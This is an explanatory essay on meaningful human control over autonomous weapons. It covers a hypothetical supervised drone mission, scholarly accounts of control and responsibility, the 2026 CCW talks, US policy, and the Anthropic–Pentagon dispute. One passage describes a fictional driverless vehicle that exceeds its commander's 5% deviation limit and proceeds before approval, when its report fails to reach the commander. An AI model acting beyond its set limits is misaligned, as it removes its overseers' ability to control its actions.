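The drones might meet the technology requirement if testers know what fools them. The commander has information about the road but not about who will be on it. Timely intervention is the hardest element to judge. The supervisor could stop any one of the 120 attacks but can't review them all. The mission passes if the "potential" for intervention means that each attack can be stopped on its own, but it fails if the supervisor must have a real chance to stop every wrong attack, because a third of the alerts go unseen.

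Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre took a more military view in a 2015 paper. Wood quotes them as saying that, since the bow and arrow, armed forces have had to ensure appropriate control over weapons so that they are "used effectively and as intended". By that description alone, 114 correct attacks and three wrong ones could count as controlled if the commander expected roughly that result and accepted it. The supervisor would improve the results but would not be essential to control.

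In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control, as Wood explains. *Tracking* requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. *Tracing* requires that at least one person involved has a proper moral understanding of what the system does, so that its actions can be traced back to that person.

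A family in a truck is a moral reason not to attack it. A supervisor can respond to that reason, but a drone that only matches shapes can't. If the supervisor counts as part of the system, a veto can therefore supply the response to moral reasons, or tracking, that the drone lacks. But it does this only for the alerts the supervisor examines, so the mission fails the tracking condition for the other 40. The mission may still meet the tracing condition if the commander or supervisor understands how the drones behave and what their mistakes would mean. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven themselves concluded that autonomous weapons fail the tracking condition.

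### Control that varies with the weapon

These accounts apply one test to every weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) think a single test will be too loose for some weapons and too strict for others. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, they propose that the required control depend on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works.

Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that people must always keep three roles: they must be able to stop a weapon's failures from harming civilians, they must be open to being held responsible in court for crimes, and they must make the decisions about human life, because a machine is not a moral agent. To protect these roles, Amoroso and Tamburrini make strict human control the default and allow looser control only where states have agreed to an exception.

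| Division of the task | When it would be acceptable |
|---|---|
| A person selects the targets and starts the attack | By default |
| Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them | By default |
| Software selects targets and a person must approve them | By agreed exception, for example against people in places without civilians, such as the high seas |
| Software selects and attacks, and a person can veto | By agreed exception, only for defence against objects such as incoming missiles |
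| Software selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Not acceptable, unless limits on area and time are so tight that the targeting decisions are clearly human |

The twenty drones fail this test however good their supervisor is, because they are used offensively, look for targets as they appear, and attack vehicles with people inside. If the same drones hovered over an ammunition depot and attacked only incoming drones, a veto could be enough. Even approval counts as an exception under this scheme, because an operator who only approves or rejects the software's choice has less control than the default requires.

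Amoroso and Tamburrini also say that automation bias demonstrably gets worse when a person can only override the machine. The few experiments that compare approval with a veto only weakly support that claim. Their better argument for the strict default is that nobody can reliably predict how these weapons will behave in a crowded, changing place. But the default would also keep a useful and fairly safe weapon forbidden until states agreed on an exception, which could take years.

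### Each attack, or the whole mission

Article 36's *The United Kingdom and lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2016) asks Britain to support meaningful human control over "every individual attack". Human Rights Watch, in a passage quoted by Wood, likewise says that people should control individual attacks, "not simply overall operations".

Wood calls the requirement that a person control each attack while it happens a ban in disguise. Under this standard, no weapon could ever attack by itself, so it doesn't separate good uses of autonomy from bad ones. It would also rule out missile defences that few people object to. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) comes close to accepting the charge, because it defines fully autonomous weapons as ones that select and engage targets without meaningful human control, and Human Rights Watch openly wants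 a ban on them.

Part of the dispute is over what counts as an "attack". Wood points out that in law the word can cover a larger combined operation as well as a single strike. If the hour over the road is one attack, the commander decided on it by launching the drones, but if it is 117 attacks, nobody decided on the ones the supervisor didn't see. Counting the whole hour as one attack meets the wording of the standard but doesn't protect people in a truck targeted by mistake.

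On Wood's account, a weapon is under meaningful human control if its user knows it well enough to foresee roughly what it will do, and can set limits that narrow the possible results. The user can limit the damage by choosing the hardware, since a drone with one grenade can't bring down a large building. The user can also choose the place, the time and the signs by which the weapon recognises a target. If an anti-tank weapon can't tell tanks from bulldozers, a careful commander keeps it away from building sites, or uses it at night when the bulldozers are parked. By this standard, the twenty drones are under meaningful human control if their commander has taken this kind of care, even without a supervisor.

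Choosing when to fly a mission can protect civilians far more than the veto does, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 30 civilian trucks an hour use the road by day and only two by night, and that without any review the drones would make six wrong attacks an hour by day, all on these trucks. If the software makes mistakes at the same rate in the dark, an unsupervised night mission would make 0.4 wrong attacks an hour, compared with 2.8 for a supervised day mission.

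Limits set in advance work only while the commander's expectations hold. If the enemy shells a nearby town and its people flee by truck at midnight, the night mission becomes more dangerous than the day mission. A supervisor could see that something had changed, but a limit set at dusk would stay the same. Amoroso and Tamburrini make this objection to the Dutch government's "wider loop" approach, under which commanders exercise enough control when they plan an operation. They think the approach has some use when targets are known and mapped in advance, but little when a weapon looks for targets as they appear.

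Control before launch works best against dangers that someone can foresee, while a veto works best against surprises. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* also divides control among developers, commanders and operators. Developers choose the training data and design the display, commanders decide where and for how long to use the weapon, and operators guide, watch and stop it. The article calls operators a final safeguard but says that in some ways they have the least control. That is persuasive for the supervisor of the twenty drones, because other people chose the software, the target profile, the road and the workload.

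Wood also reverses the usual ranking of systems by distinguishing machines that extend a person's will from machines onto which people offload it. An autonomous weapon can extend a commander's will because the commander has to think the whole attack through before launch. Analysts can offload their will onto software that only recommends targets, if they come to defer to it. The Israeli officers' description of Lavender fits this worry well. The twenty drones could extend the commander's will while the supervisor offloads theirs by going along with the alerts.

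Wood says that a person who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun, though not over where the bullets land, and is using that control negligently. His standard for meaningful control makes sense for deciding whom to blame, but it is too weak for protecting bystanders, because a person firing blindly can meet it.

### The US case for "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States rejects a fixed standard of control. Its policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article on the website of the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy at West Point, sets out the reasoning. The law of war already requires human judgement about who is a civilian, how much harm is excessive and what precautions to take. A fixed rule could also put US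 forces at a disadvantage against enemies who ignore it. And commanders, operators and the people who approve weapons remain accountable whatever the machine does.

The United States also holds that no single level of human input suits every weapon. A system that shoots down drones over a base under attack may need less than a drone that hunts for targets in a city. Amoroso and Tamburrini would agree with this. They differ from the United States mainly on who decides. They would forbid loose control until states had jointly accepted it, while US officials judge for themselves what is appropriate.

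The US standard could permit or forbid the mission over the road, because it sets no limit on how many alerts a supervisor may miss or how many wrong attacks are acceptable. A responsible officer could insist on three more supervisors, while a careless one could send the drones out with none. In the Lieber Institute article's example, a naval operator authorises an attack on a suspected hostile vessel while AI tracks it. Because this attack needs the operator's approval, the example doesn't help show when a veto is enough.

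In March 2026, US diplomats rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. On its face, this wording emphasizes how honestly a person tries rather than what they can do. The supervisor of the twenty drones might work hard and in good faith for the whole hour and still miss a third of the alerts. The Lieber Institute article also cites the reports about Lavender as evidence that a flexible standard can quickly lead to oversight in name only when there are too many targets.

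### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues, who argue for trusting robots more like subordinates, propose "meaningful human command" as an alternative to meaningful human control. The commander sets a mission's purpose and limits, and the machine works out the rest. It may divide the task and pass parts to other machines. They argue that requiring constant supervision gives the enemy a link to jam and loses the speed that made autonomy attractive.

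The twenty drones could meet this standard without anyone reviewing each truck if the commander's orders were clear and testing had shown that the drones stayed within them.

The proposal's own example, a fictional rescue, shows what can go wrong. A driverless vehicle is carrying a wounded soldier to hospital, and the commander has told it to report back with a recommendation if leaving the planned route would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle sends a message, detects that it was not delivered, and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour when the vehicle is already partway through it.

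That is sensible behaviour for an ambulance, but it would be dangerous in a weapon. If an armed drone lost contact and left its permitted area because this served the commander's purpose, approval afterwards would not help the people it hit.

### Who is to blame for an attack nobody could stop

Suppose one of the 40 unseen alerts was for the truck with the family in it, and the time for a veto ran out while the supervisor was checking another truck. It seems unfair to blame someone who was doing the job properly and couldn't look at two trucks at once. It would seem fairer to blame a supervisor who had left the screen to make a phone call.

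Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher whom Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss, defines control in a way that fits this intuition. A person controls an outcome if they can give an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and it wouldn't come about in those situations without the order. The supervisor controls whether the family survives only if a veto would reliably have saved them and they would have died without it. In the earlier example where the link worked for only 60% of attacks, the supervisor wouldn't have had this control even with the right truck on the screen.

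The commander is a better candidate for blame, having known that one person couldn't review 120 alerts an hour. But convicting somebody of a war crime usually requires proof of intent or knowledge. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe how everyone involved could have a defence. The commander could say that the software made a bizarre mistake that nobody expected. The programmers could say that they couldn't test it in every possible battle, and the officials who approved it could say that their role was limited. Each defence may be true, so there may be nobody who is guilty, a problem known as the *responsibility gap*.

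Several writers deny that the responsibility gap exists or think it manageable. Susanne Burri, whose argument Amoroso and Tamburrini also discuss, says a conscientious commander will use such weapons only where the weapons can recognise the conditions that make killing permissible. A commander who uses them elsewhere is responsible for the result. Hepworth and colleagues say that every use of a weapon follows from a chain of human decisions, so there is always a chain of responsibility. The US government likewise says that people remain accountable.

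There is a chain of people who made decisions, but it is harder to show that any of them did something blameworthy. The state can still owe compensation, but Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that compensation repairs harm, while criminal law condemns and punishes wrongdoing, so one can't replace the other. They cite the Nuremberg Tribunal's statement that international crimes "are committed by men, not by abstract entities".

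The gap is probably smaller than this suggests, because wars without autonomous weapons have one too. A pilot who honestly mistakes a family's truck for a military one usually hasn't committed a war crime either. Some of the blame that a supervisor escapes also belongs to whoever set the workload. Investigators will find it hard to judge what a supervisor should have noticed in 45 seconds, but they can much more easily judge a written order that gave one person twenty drones if they know how many alerts testers had found a person could review.

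Adding a supervisor can lead investigators to assign responsibility less fairly. They may stop at the supervisor, who didn't press the stop button, when they would otherwise have had to ask why the commander launched the drones.

### Would a more accurate machine need a veto?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has suggested that autonomous weapons might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers. As Amoroso and Tamburrini summarise his argument, a machine could follow more cautious rules about when to fire, aim more precisely, and act without fear or anger. Arkin also warned of "daunting problems", such as recognising targets well enough, and didn't assume the effort would succeed.

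Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that a machine could perform better than people on average and still make terrible mistakes that a person would easily avoid. In tests designed to fool them, image-recognition systems have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. Because people and machines tend to fail in different ways, one can catch the other's errors.

That answer works better for a veto than for other kinds of human involvement, because a supervisor who can only stop attacks can't start a wrong one. But a veto does harm when it stops a correct attack that would have protected somebody. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an accurate weapon would make 1,000 attacks, ten of them wrong, and its supervisor stops half of the wrong attacks and 5% of the correct ones. The veto prevents five wrong attacks but also stops about 50 correct ones.

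Whether the veto is worth using depends on what the weapon attacks. Suppose a wrong attack harms civilians as much as an enemy weapon that gets through and hits them. The veto then does more harm than good if more than about one in ten of the 50 surviving targets later hits civilians. Drones flying at a city could easily exceed that rate. Supply trucks on a country road probably wouldn't, although an army that vetoes a drone strike might use artillery instead and hit more people. The argument from accuracy is therefore strong for defending a city and much weaker for the twenty drones attacking supply trucks.

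The objection from dignity would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, whom Amoroso and Tamburrini quote, argues that even in war people must acknowledge each other as persons. When a machine launches an attack, nobody decides whether this particular person should live or die, and he finds that "profoundly disrespectful". Burri disagrees. She compares an autonomous weapon to a lion, which isn't being selfish or inconsiderate when it hunts its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini think the comparison leaves out the difference between checking that a target is legitimate and weighing the value of a life.

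A veto could meet Sparrow's objection when the supervisor looks at the people in the truck and decides to let the attack go ahead, but not for the 40 alerts that nobody saw. However, a gun crew shelling a distant trench doesn't decide about each soldier either. Anyone who accepts artillery therefore needs to explain why a drone is more disrespectful, perhaps because it singles out its victim and a shell doesn't. The objection is weakest when the target is a missile or an empty vehicle, and most defenders of human control also accept a veto in those cases.

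### Is control the right thing to ask for?

Holland Michel thinks the word "meaningful" is too vague to be useful in practice. Some people think meaningful control requires a hand on the trigger, while others think an engineer can exercise some control by writing part of the targeting code. He would replace the word with "mindful", meaning that the user is present, conscious and undistracted. For example, the interface might make users check other sources for civilians before they could approve an attack. Supervision of the twenty drones would fail this standard, since nobody can be mindful of alerts they never see. Mindfulness would also be hard to check under a veto system, because a supervisor who agrees with an attack and one who isn't paying attention both do nothing.

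Critics are only partly right that meaningful human control is a vague standard. Hepworth and colleagues, who dislike the standard, cite two reviews that found four common elements in existing definitions: trained and well-informed operators, a real chance to intervene, predictable and well-tested technology, and accountability. These are close to the four that Roff and Moyes listed. People largely agree on the elements but disagree about how much of each is needed. Lawyers often work with terms that are no more exact, such as "excessive" harm to civilians.

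A supervisor can also be there for different reasons, and few rules specify which. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, lists several, including correcting the system's errors, stopping it in an emergency, slowing decisions down, keeping someone accountable and protecting dignity. The person watching the twenty drones might do well at stopping them in an emergency, if one button grounds the fleet when it starts attacking tractors, but is a poor check on attacks against individual trucks.

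A deeper objection is that control may not secure what people want from it. A soldier who aims a rifle at a prisoner has complete control, but the killing is still unlawful and an insult to the victim's dignity. If the soldier hides the body, nobody may answer for it. The captain of the Vincennes also had real control over his missiles when his ship shot down a civilian airliner. Control may not always be necessary either, since a weapon that attacked only warships far from other traffic could stay within the law without a supervisor. On this view, states should ask directly for lawful attacks, respect for human dignity and accountability.

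That objection refutes the view that control is enough by itself, but it is weaker against the view that control is a precaution. A working veto doesn't make a supervisor conscientious, but it gives a conscientious supervisor a way to prevent a wrong attack. The standard should be treated as a minimum, which a weapon can meet and still be unlawful to use.

### What air defence has made normal

Militaries have been setting a standard for meaningful human control through the weapons they buy and use, while writers debate what it should be. Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts made this argument in *Meaning-less Human Control*, their 2021 report on air defence systems, and Bode repeats it in her 2025 paper. At least 89 states have air defence systems, which designers have steadily automated since the 1960s. In the French Crotale system, for example, the operator has only a limited time to override the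 software's choice.

According to Bode, the operator's role has become smaller and harder. Operators must act within seconds, often without fully understanding what the system is doing. Bode's analysis draws on the Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns and on the destruction of airliners over Ukraine in 2014 and near Tehran in 2020. Bode concludes that states have come to treat this reduced control as "appropriate" without ever openly deciding to, as the standard fell from one design to the next over several decades.

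She sees the same thing with loitering munitions, the drones that circle until they find a target. Most manufacturers say that a person stays in or on the loop, but many also hint that their drones could attack on their own. Before the UN panel's report on Libya, the maker of the Kargu-2 advertised "both autonomous and manual modes". Afterwards it stressed that an operator carries out the missions.

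Militaries have bought and operated air defence systems that leave very little time to veto a shot for decades, which is strong evidence that they accept such short vetoes in air defence. It is less clear that they accept them elsewhere. A navy might accept having only a few seconds to stop a shot at a missile without accepting the same limit for a shot at a truck.

Militaries have sometimes increased human control over a weapon. With an early version of Britain's Brimstone missile, the crew could only mark out an area, and the missile found its own targets within it. Amoroso and Tamburrini report that this didn't fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had the missile modified to let a person pick the target with a laser. This is only one case, but it shows that a military can decide that choosing the area gives people too little control, and modify a weapon to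 give them more.

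## What rules on human control have states accepted?

No treaty specifically governs autonomous weapons, but armed forces that use them must still follow international humanitarian law. That law sets out what the people who plan and carry out attacks must find out and weigh, but not who must trigger a weapon or when.

A commander could therefore comply without anyone approving each shot, for example by sending a weapon that recognises only tanks into an empty stretch of desert. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) quotes Tim McFarland, a legal scholar at the University of Queensland, who sees no rules of humanitarian law that "necessarily preclude a degree of reliance on machines". Elliot Winter, who wrote the article, considers this a minority view and wants close supervision. But much of what he cites against McFarland's view concerns how militaries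 should design and use weapons, not what the law already requires.

An attack can be unlawful even if no rule requires a human to approve it. If a commander sends drones over a road where the drones can't distinguish military trucks from civilian ones, the launch may be illegal whether or not someone is watching the screen.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, also requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. (The British campaign group took its name from this article.) Lawyers reviewing the road drone would study its test results and intended uses, and might clear it for open desert but not for towns. They could make a human supervisor a condition of use, but the article doesn't require this. They would also finish the review long before the drone encountered any particular truck.

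The United States is not a party to the protocol and reviews weapons under its own policy. States review their own weapons and seldom publish the results, so outsiders can rarely tell how strict a review was.

### What the 2025 draft asked for

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. In 2021 a majority wanted to negotiate binding rules, but Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing it, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). In 2023 the parties gave a group of government experts until 2026 to agree on "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which meant drafting the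 content of possible rules while leaving open whether they would be binding.

The group's draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" for autonomous weapons to comply with international law. It then lists measures that states should take:

- keep the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations;
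- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission without a person;
- make sure that people can deactivate it in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself;
- keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

Because of the "and/or", a drone that nobody can contact satisfies that measure if it shuts itself down after an hour, just as a drone with an attentive operator and an off switch does. The list includes neither approval of each attack nor a veto over it. JURIST makes a similar criticism of the chair's April 2026 text, which set out much the same conditions without settling how far an operator must be able to intervene. The draft relies mostly on limits that people set before launch, much as the 1907 rules on sea mines did.

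### What the final report kept and lost

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, later told a United Nations meeting. The report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). It also describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and restricts systems that can't comply with the law. But Human Rights Watch says Russia, the United States and others weakened the text.

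On 3 September the chair circulated a revision without an earlier paragraph on manufacturing weapons that can't be used lawfully. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he dropped it because some delegations thought "shall" sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal. Switzerland called the remaining text a minimum basis and warned that further cuts could put the whole package at risk.

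UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that US and Russian delegations had several more safeguards removed in the final stage. These included requirements that systems work predictably and reliably, a provision on ethics, and a requirement that a person verify any target identified by AI before a strike.

| Provision | Where it appeared | What happened in September 2026 |
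|---|---|---|
| Human judgement and control needed to comply with the law | December 2025 and August 2026 drafts | Stayed in |
| No manufacture or transfer of weapons that can't be used lawfully | December 2025 draft | Chair took it out on 3 September |
| Predictability, reliability and traceability | August 2026 draft | Missing from the final report |
| Due regard for ethical considerations | December 2025 draft | Missing, according to the Post's account |
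| Human check of a target identified by AI | Exact wording unclear | Missing, according to the Post's account |

Other sources support parts of this account. An ICRC working paper (2026) shows that the August draft required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, and heise online's *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter* lists the first three as missing from what the group adopted.

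The reported human check is harder to match to a specific clause. The December draft had no separate rule that a person must verify each target. The nearest clause called for a human to assess legal obligations, especially the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. Negotiators may have added a stricter rule in 2026, or the Post may have been describing a version of that clause. If so, the text lost a duty to make a legal assessment, which a commander could arguably have carried out before launch. States did not abolish an existing rule in either case, because the drafts had no legal force.

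### A shared description, with room to disagree

The final report is clearer about which weapons it covers. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair read out the understandings behind the report's description of an autonomous weapon shortly before the group adopted it. Under these understandings, coverage depends on what a system "is capable of" doing, whatever its designers intended. The description therefore covers a drone that can select and attack targets, even if its operator normally approves each strike. The Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, depends on what the weapon is intended to do.

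The chair also explained when a group of targets is specific enough to count as chosen by humans. The people planning or carrying out the attack must have determined the group themselves, for example by identifying a particular formation. If they only set a category and the system decides which members to attack, the weapon is autonomous. This is close to the Pentagon's rule on target groups. Commanders could still disagree about whether a formation of tanks counts as the same group if it has scattered by the time the drones arrive.

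States agree much less about what human control requires. At the same meeting, Türkiye said it could join the consensus only on the understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations. It said references to control and human judgement should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use, and that the text allows a weapon to act autonomously within limits a person has already authorised. No other delegation replied before the chair suspended the meeting, but silence at that stage doesn't mean the other delegations agreed.

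Under Türkiye's reading, a commander may exercise enough control by setting an area, a time and a target type. States that wanted a stronger text could read the same words as requiring a person who can intervene during the attack. Both could therefore support the report without agreeing on whether supervised autonomy satisfies it.

### Two more years to write an instrument

The CCW's Review Conference, held every five years, met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on rules. The conference instead told the experts to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report.

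States deliberately avoided the verb "negotiate" because some delegations objected to it, the conference president told reporters, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts will work through 2027 and 2028 and then recommend what legal form the instrument should take, according to the Turkish outlet Anews. It could become a binding protocol or non-binding political guidance.

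This is still more than states managed in 2021, when they agreed only to spend ten days the following year discussing possible measures. The experts now have a fixed period, an agreed starting text and the task of producing an instrument. But the parties will again need consensus to adopt it, so any state that opposes binding rules in 2028 can block them.

Heise online reports that Russia also used procedural objections to stop much of the conference's other work. States couldn't complete their regular review of the existing protocols on weapons such as mines and incendiaries.

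### Why governments want different rules

According to heise online, the United States thinks existing law is enough and a fixed standard would handicap its forces, and in November it asked for five more years of talks. Russia also considers existing law sufficient, Reuters reported in March 2026. At a UN debate in 2023, a Russian diplomat acknowledged that many delegations put human control first but said that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different" (Hiebert, 2026, *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*).

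Existing law already prohibits using a weapon among civilians if it can't distinguish them from soldiers. But it leaves open important questions that new rules could settle, such as whether the duty to verify a target continues after someone activates the weapon. Two armies could use identical drones, give their supervisors very different duties, and both claim to comply.

Heise online reports that Israel also rejects binding rules. Human Rights Watch linked the resistance of Israel and the other blocking states to their heavy investment in military AI. Human Rights Watch is a campaign group, however, and a government that has invested heavily in these weapons and expects to depend on them for defence could oppose limits without wanting to escape the law.

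China's position is less clear. In 2021, Human Rights Watch counted China among 40 states that wanted new law on autonomous weapons, but China supported a ban only on their use. Such a ban would let it keep developing them in case its rivals broke the rules. Hiebert calls the policy strategically ambiguous and cites research on Chinese military purchasing that found prototypes meant to identify and strike targets. China endorsed a voluntary declaration on military AI at a summit in 2023 but refused to sign the declarations at later summits. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit signed its declaration, and Israel, Russia and the United States also refused.

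Ukraine was among the states that supported or could accept a CCW protocol, according to LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site that cites The Guardian. Ukraine might still be able to use its Octopus interceptor drones under such a protocol, even though it has removed human approval from them. Most proposals would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, and a weapon that destroys incoming drones could well be among those regulated. Strict limits on weapons that search for vehicles behind the front would hurt Ukraine more.

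Britain took a middle position in the September talks. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate welcomed the revised draft as clearer and more concise, and wanted the text to be legally and operationally sound. In a 2022 policy on military AI, the government ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That wording might still allow a weapon to select targets within limits set by a person.

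Supporters of a treaty worry most that militaries will come to depend on these weapons before any rules exist. In a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch (2026) warned of unlawful killings, biased algorithms and attacks for which nobody is held accountable. The three groups wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. Anews reports that the UN human rights office also warns that armed groups and criminals could obtain weapons that target people. A treaty among states would not bind criminals directly, but it could reduce the supply of these weapons.

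The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants binding rules because users may be unable to predict what an autonomous weapon will hit. In its August paper, the ICRC (2026) again proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and allowing others to target only objects that are military by nature. After the conference, it said states had missed an opportunity.

### What the votes show

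Support for negotiations is broad, but the counts measure different things. In September, 76 states backed moving to negotiations, including 70 CCW parties, or about 55% of all CCW parties. By Stop Killer Robots' count, the number of states in favour of a treaty rose to more than 95 during the November conference.

A month before the conference, 163 states, or 84% of the UN's 193 members, voted for a resolution in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament. The resolution called for states to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons, according to a Red Cross statement quoted by Anews. The figures differ from those for the CCW partly because the General Assembly has more members. Some governments may also be willing to negotiate an instrument without having decided that it should be binding. Germany, for example, told heise online that it was ready to negotiate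 a binding protocol but might support another mandate that could win consensus.

The committee's vote doesn't oblige any state to change a weapon, but it shows that a treaty negotiated outside the CCW could attract many states. The General Assembly doesn't need consensus, and states agreed on treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions outside the CCW. But such a treaty would bind only the states that joined, and without the United States, Russia, Israel or China, it would leave out several of the militaries closest to using these weapons on a large scale.

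### The Pentagon's senior review

For US forces, the most detailed rules are in Directive 3000.09. Its main safeguard is a review by senior officials, which an autonomous weapon must pass before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. The reviewers check, among other things, that the design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement.

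The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the review. It also exempts supervised weapons that attack objects such as incoming missiles to defend crewed bases and ships, and supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles. Another exemption covers autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, which could include some jammers. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

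The twenty drones hunting trucks over a road would need the review, because supervised weapons are exempt only in those defensive roles. But the officials approve a type of weapon, so unless they attach conditions, a unit could later assign twenty drones to one supervisor even if the testers had assumed four.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump issued a memorandum ordering an update to the Pentagon's 2023 directive to reflect AI's growing abilities. The memorandum calls for "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, noted in a letter to the defence secretary that it was also meant to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and that it allowed 90 days for the update. The deadline was 3 September. The Pentagon does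 not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 directive is probably still in force.

In the letter, Gallego (2026) objected that a rushed revision could weaken testing and lead to attacks on friendly troops or civilians. He also argued that an enemy could have a reason to trick a poorly tested American weapon into killing people in an allied country, because that country might then close its bases or airspace to US forces. He asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this risk and whether allies knew when such weapons were on their territory.

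Others were less worried. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the previous update, told NOTUS in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, said the technology moves so fast that a policy can be out of date within six months. That is a reason to update the policy often, but not necessarily to weaken its tests. A Pentagon official said the department maintains in the directive that a human operator "has always been in the loop" when it uses autonomous capabilities. The directive has never required that, so the statement gives little reassurance about what a revision would keep.

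### What Congress might require

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would turn parts of the directive into law. It would require systems to allow human supervision and let operators intervene or stop them, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to receive adequate monitoring data, and systems would record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The bill would also write the review process into law and ban using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

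The bill's requirement for a way to stop the weapon goes further than the CCW draft, which would accept self-destruction instead. But a weapon could probably meet the requirement to "allow" supervision by having the right controls, even if a jammer cut the link or one person had to watch too many alerts. The bill also keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and, as NOTUS points out, doesn't specify what that judgment would look like.

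The bill's register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses may be one of its most useful provisions, because it could show how often people stop mistaken attacks. The weapons would also need proper testing. The bill gives much of this testing to the Pentagon's operational testing office, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

In its text, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology. The text is only a draft until both chambers and the president agree on a final law.

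### Can a supplier set the limit?

The AI company Anthropic sought contractual assurances that the military would not use its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use them for any lawful purpose. In March 2026, it designated the company a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

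Anthropic said it would not supply models for fully autonomous weapons until they could reliably avoid hitting civilians or friendly soldiers, according to Hiebert. In court it argued that the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic also said it had agreed to drop all its other restrictions. The Pentagon argued that restrictions a supplier builds into a model might prevent it from doing something the military needs and considers authorised.

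Two courts reached different results because the Pentagon had used two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California set aside the designation under the law that defines such a risk as sabotage or subversion by an adversary. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). That law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product, and the majority held that training restrictions into Claude fits the definition. The judges accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but said the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented,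 writing that "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the law covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The ruling concerns procurement, so it doesn't decide whether autonomous weapons are lawful or how much human control they need. But it makes it riskier for suppliers to insist on their own limits. Contract limits are also a weak safeguard when the military can change suppliers. The Pentagon reached a deal with OpenAI, another AI company, on the day it announced it would drop Anthropic.

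According to the Lieber Institute article, OpenAI's agreement refers to the Pentagon's existing requirements for human control. If the contract follows whatever policy is in force, a weaker directive would weaken the contract too. OpenAI also said it would provide its models only through the cloud, so that nobody could build them directly into a weapon. That would keep a model off a drone, but the model could still recommend targets from a headquarters.

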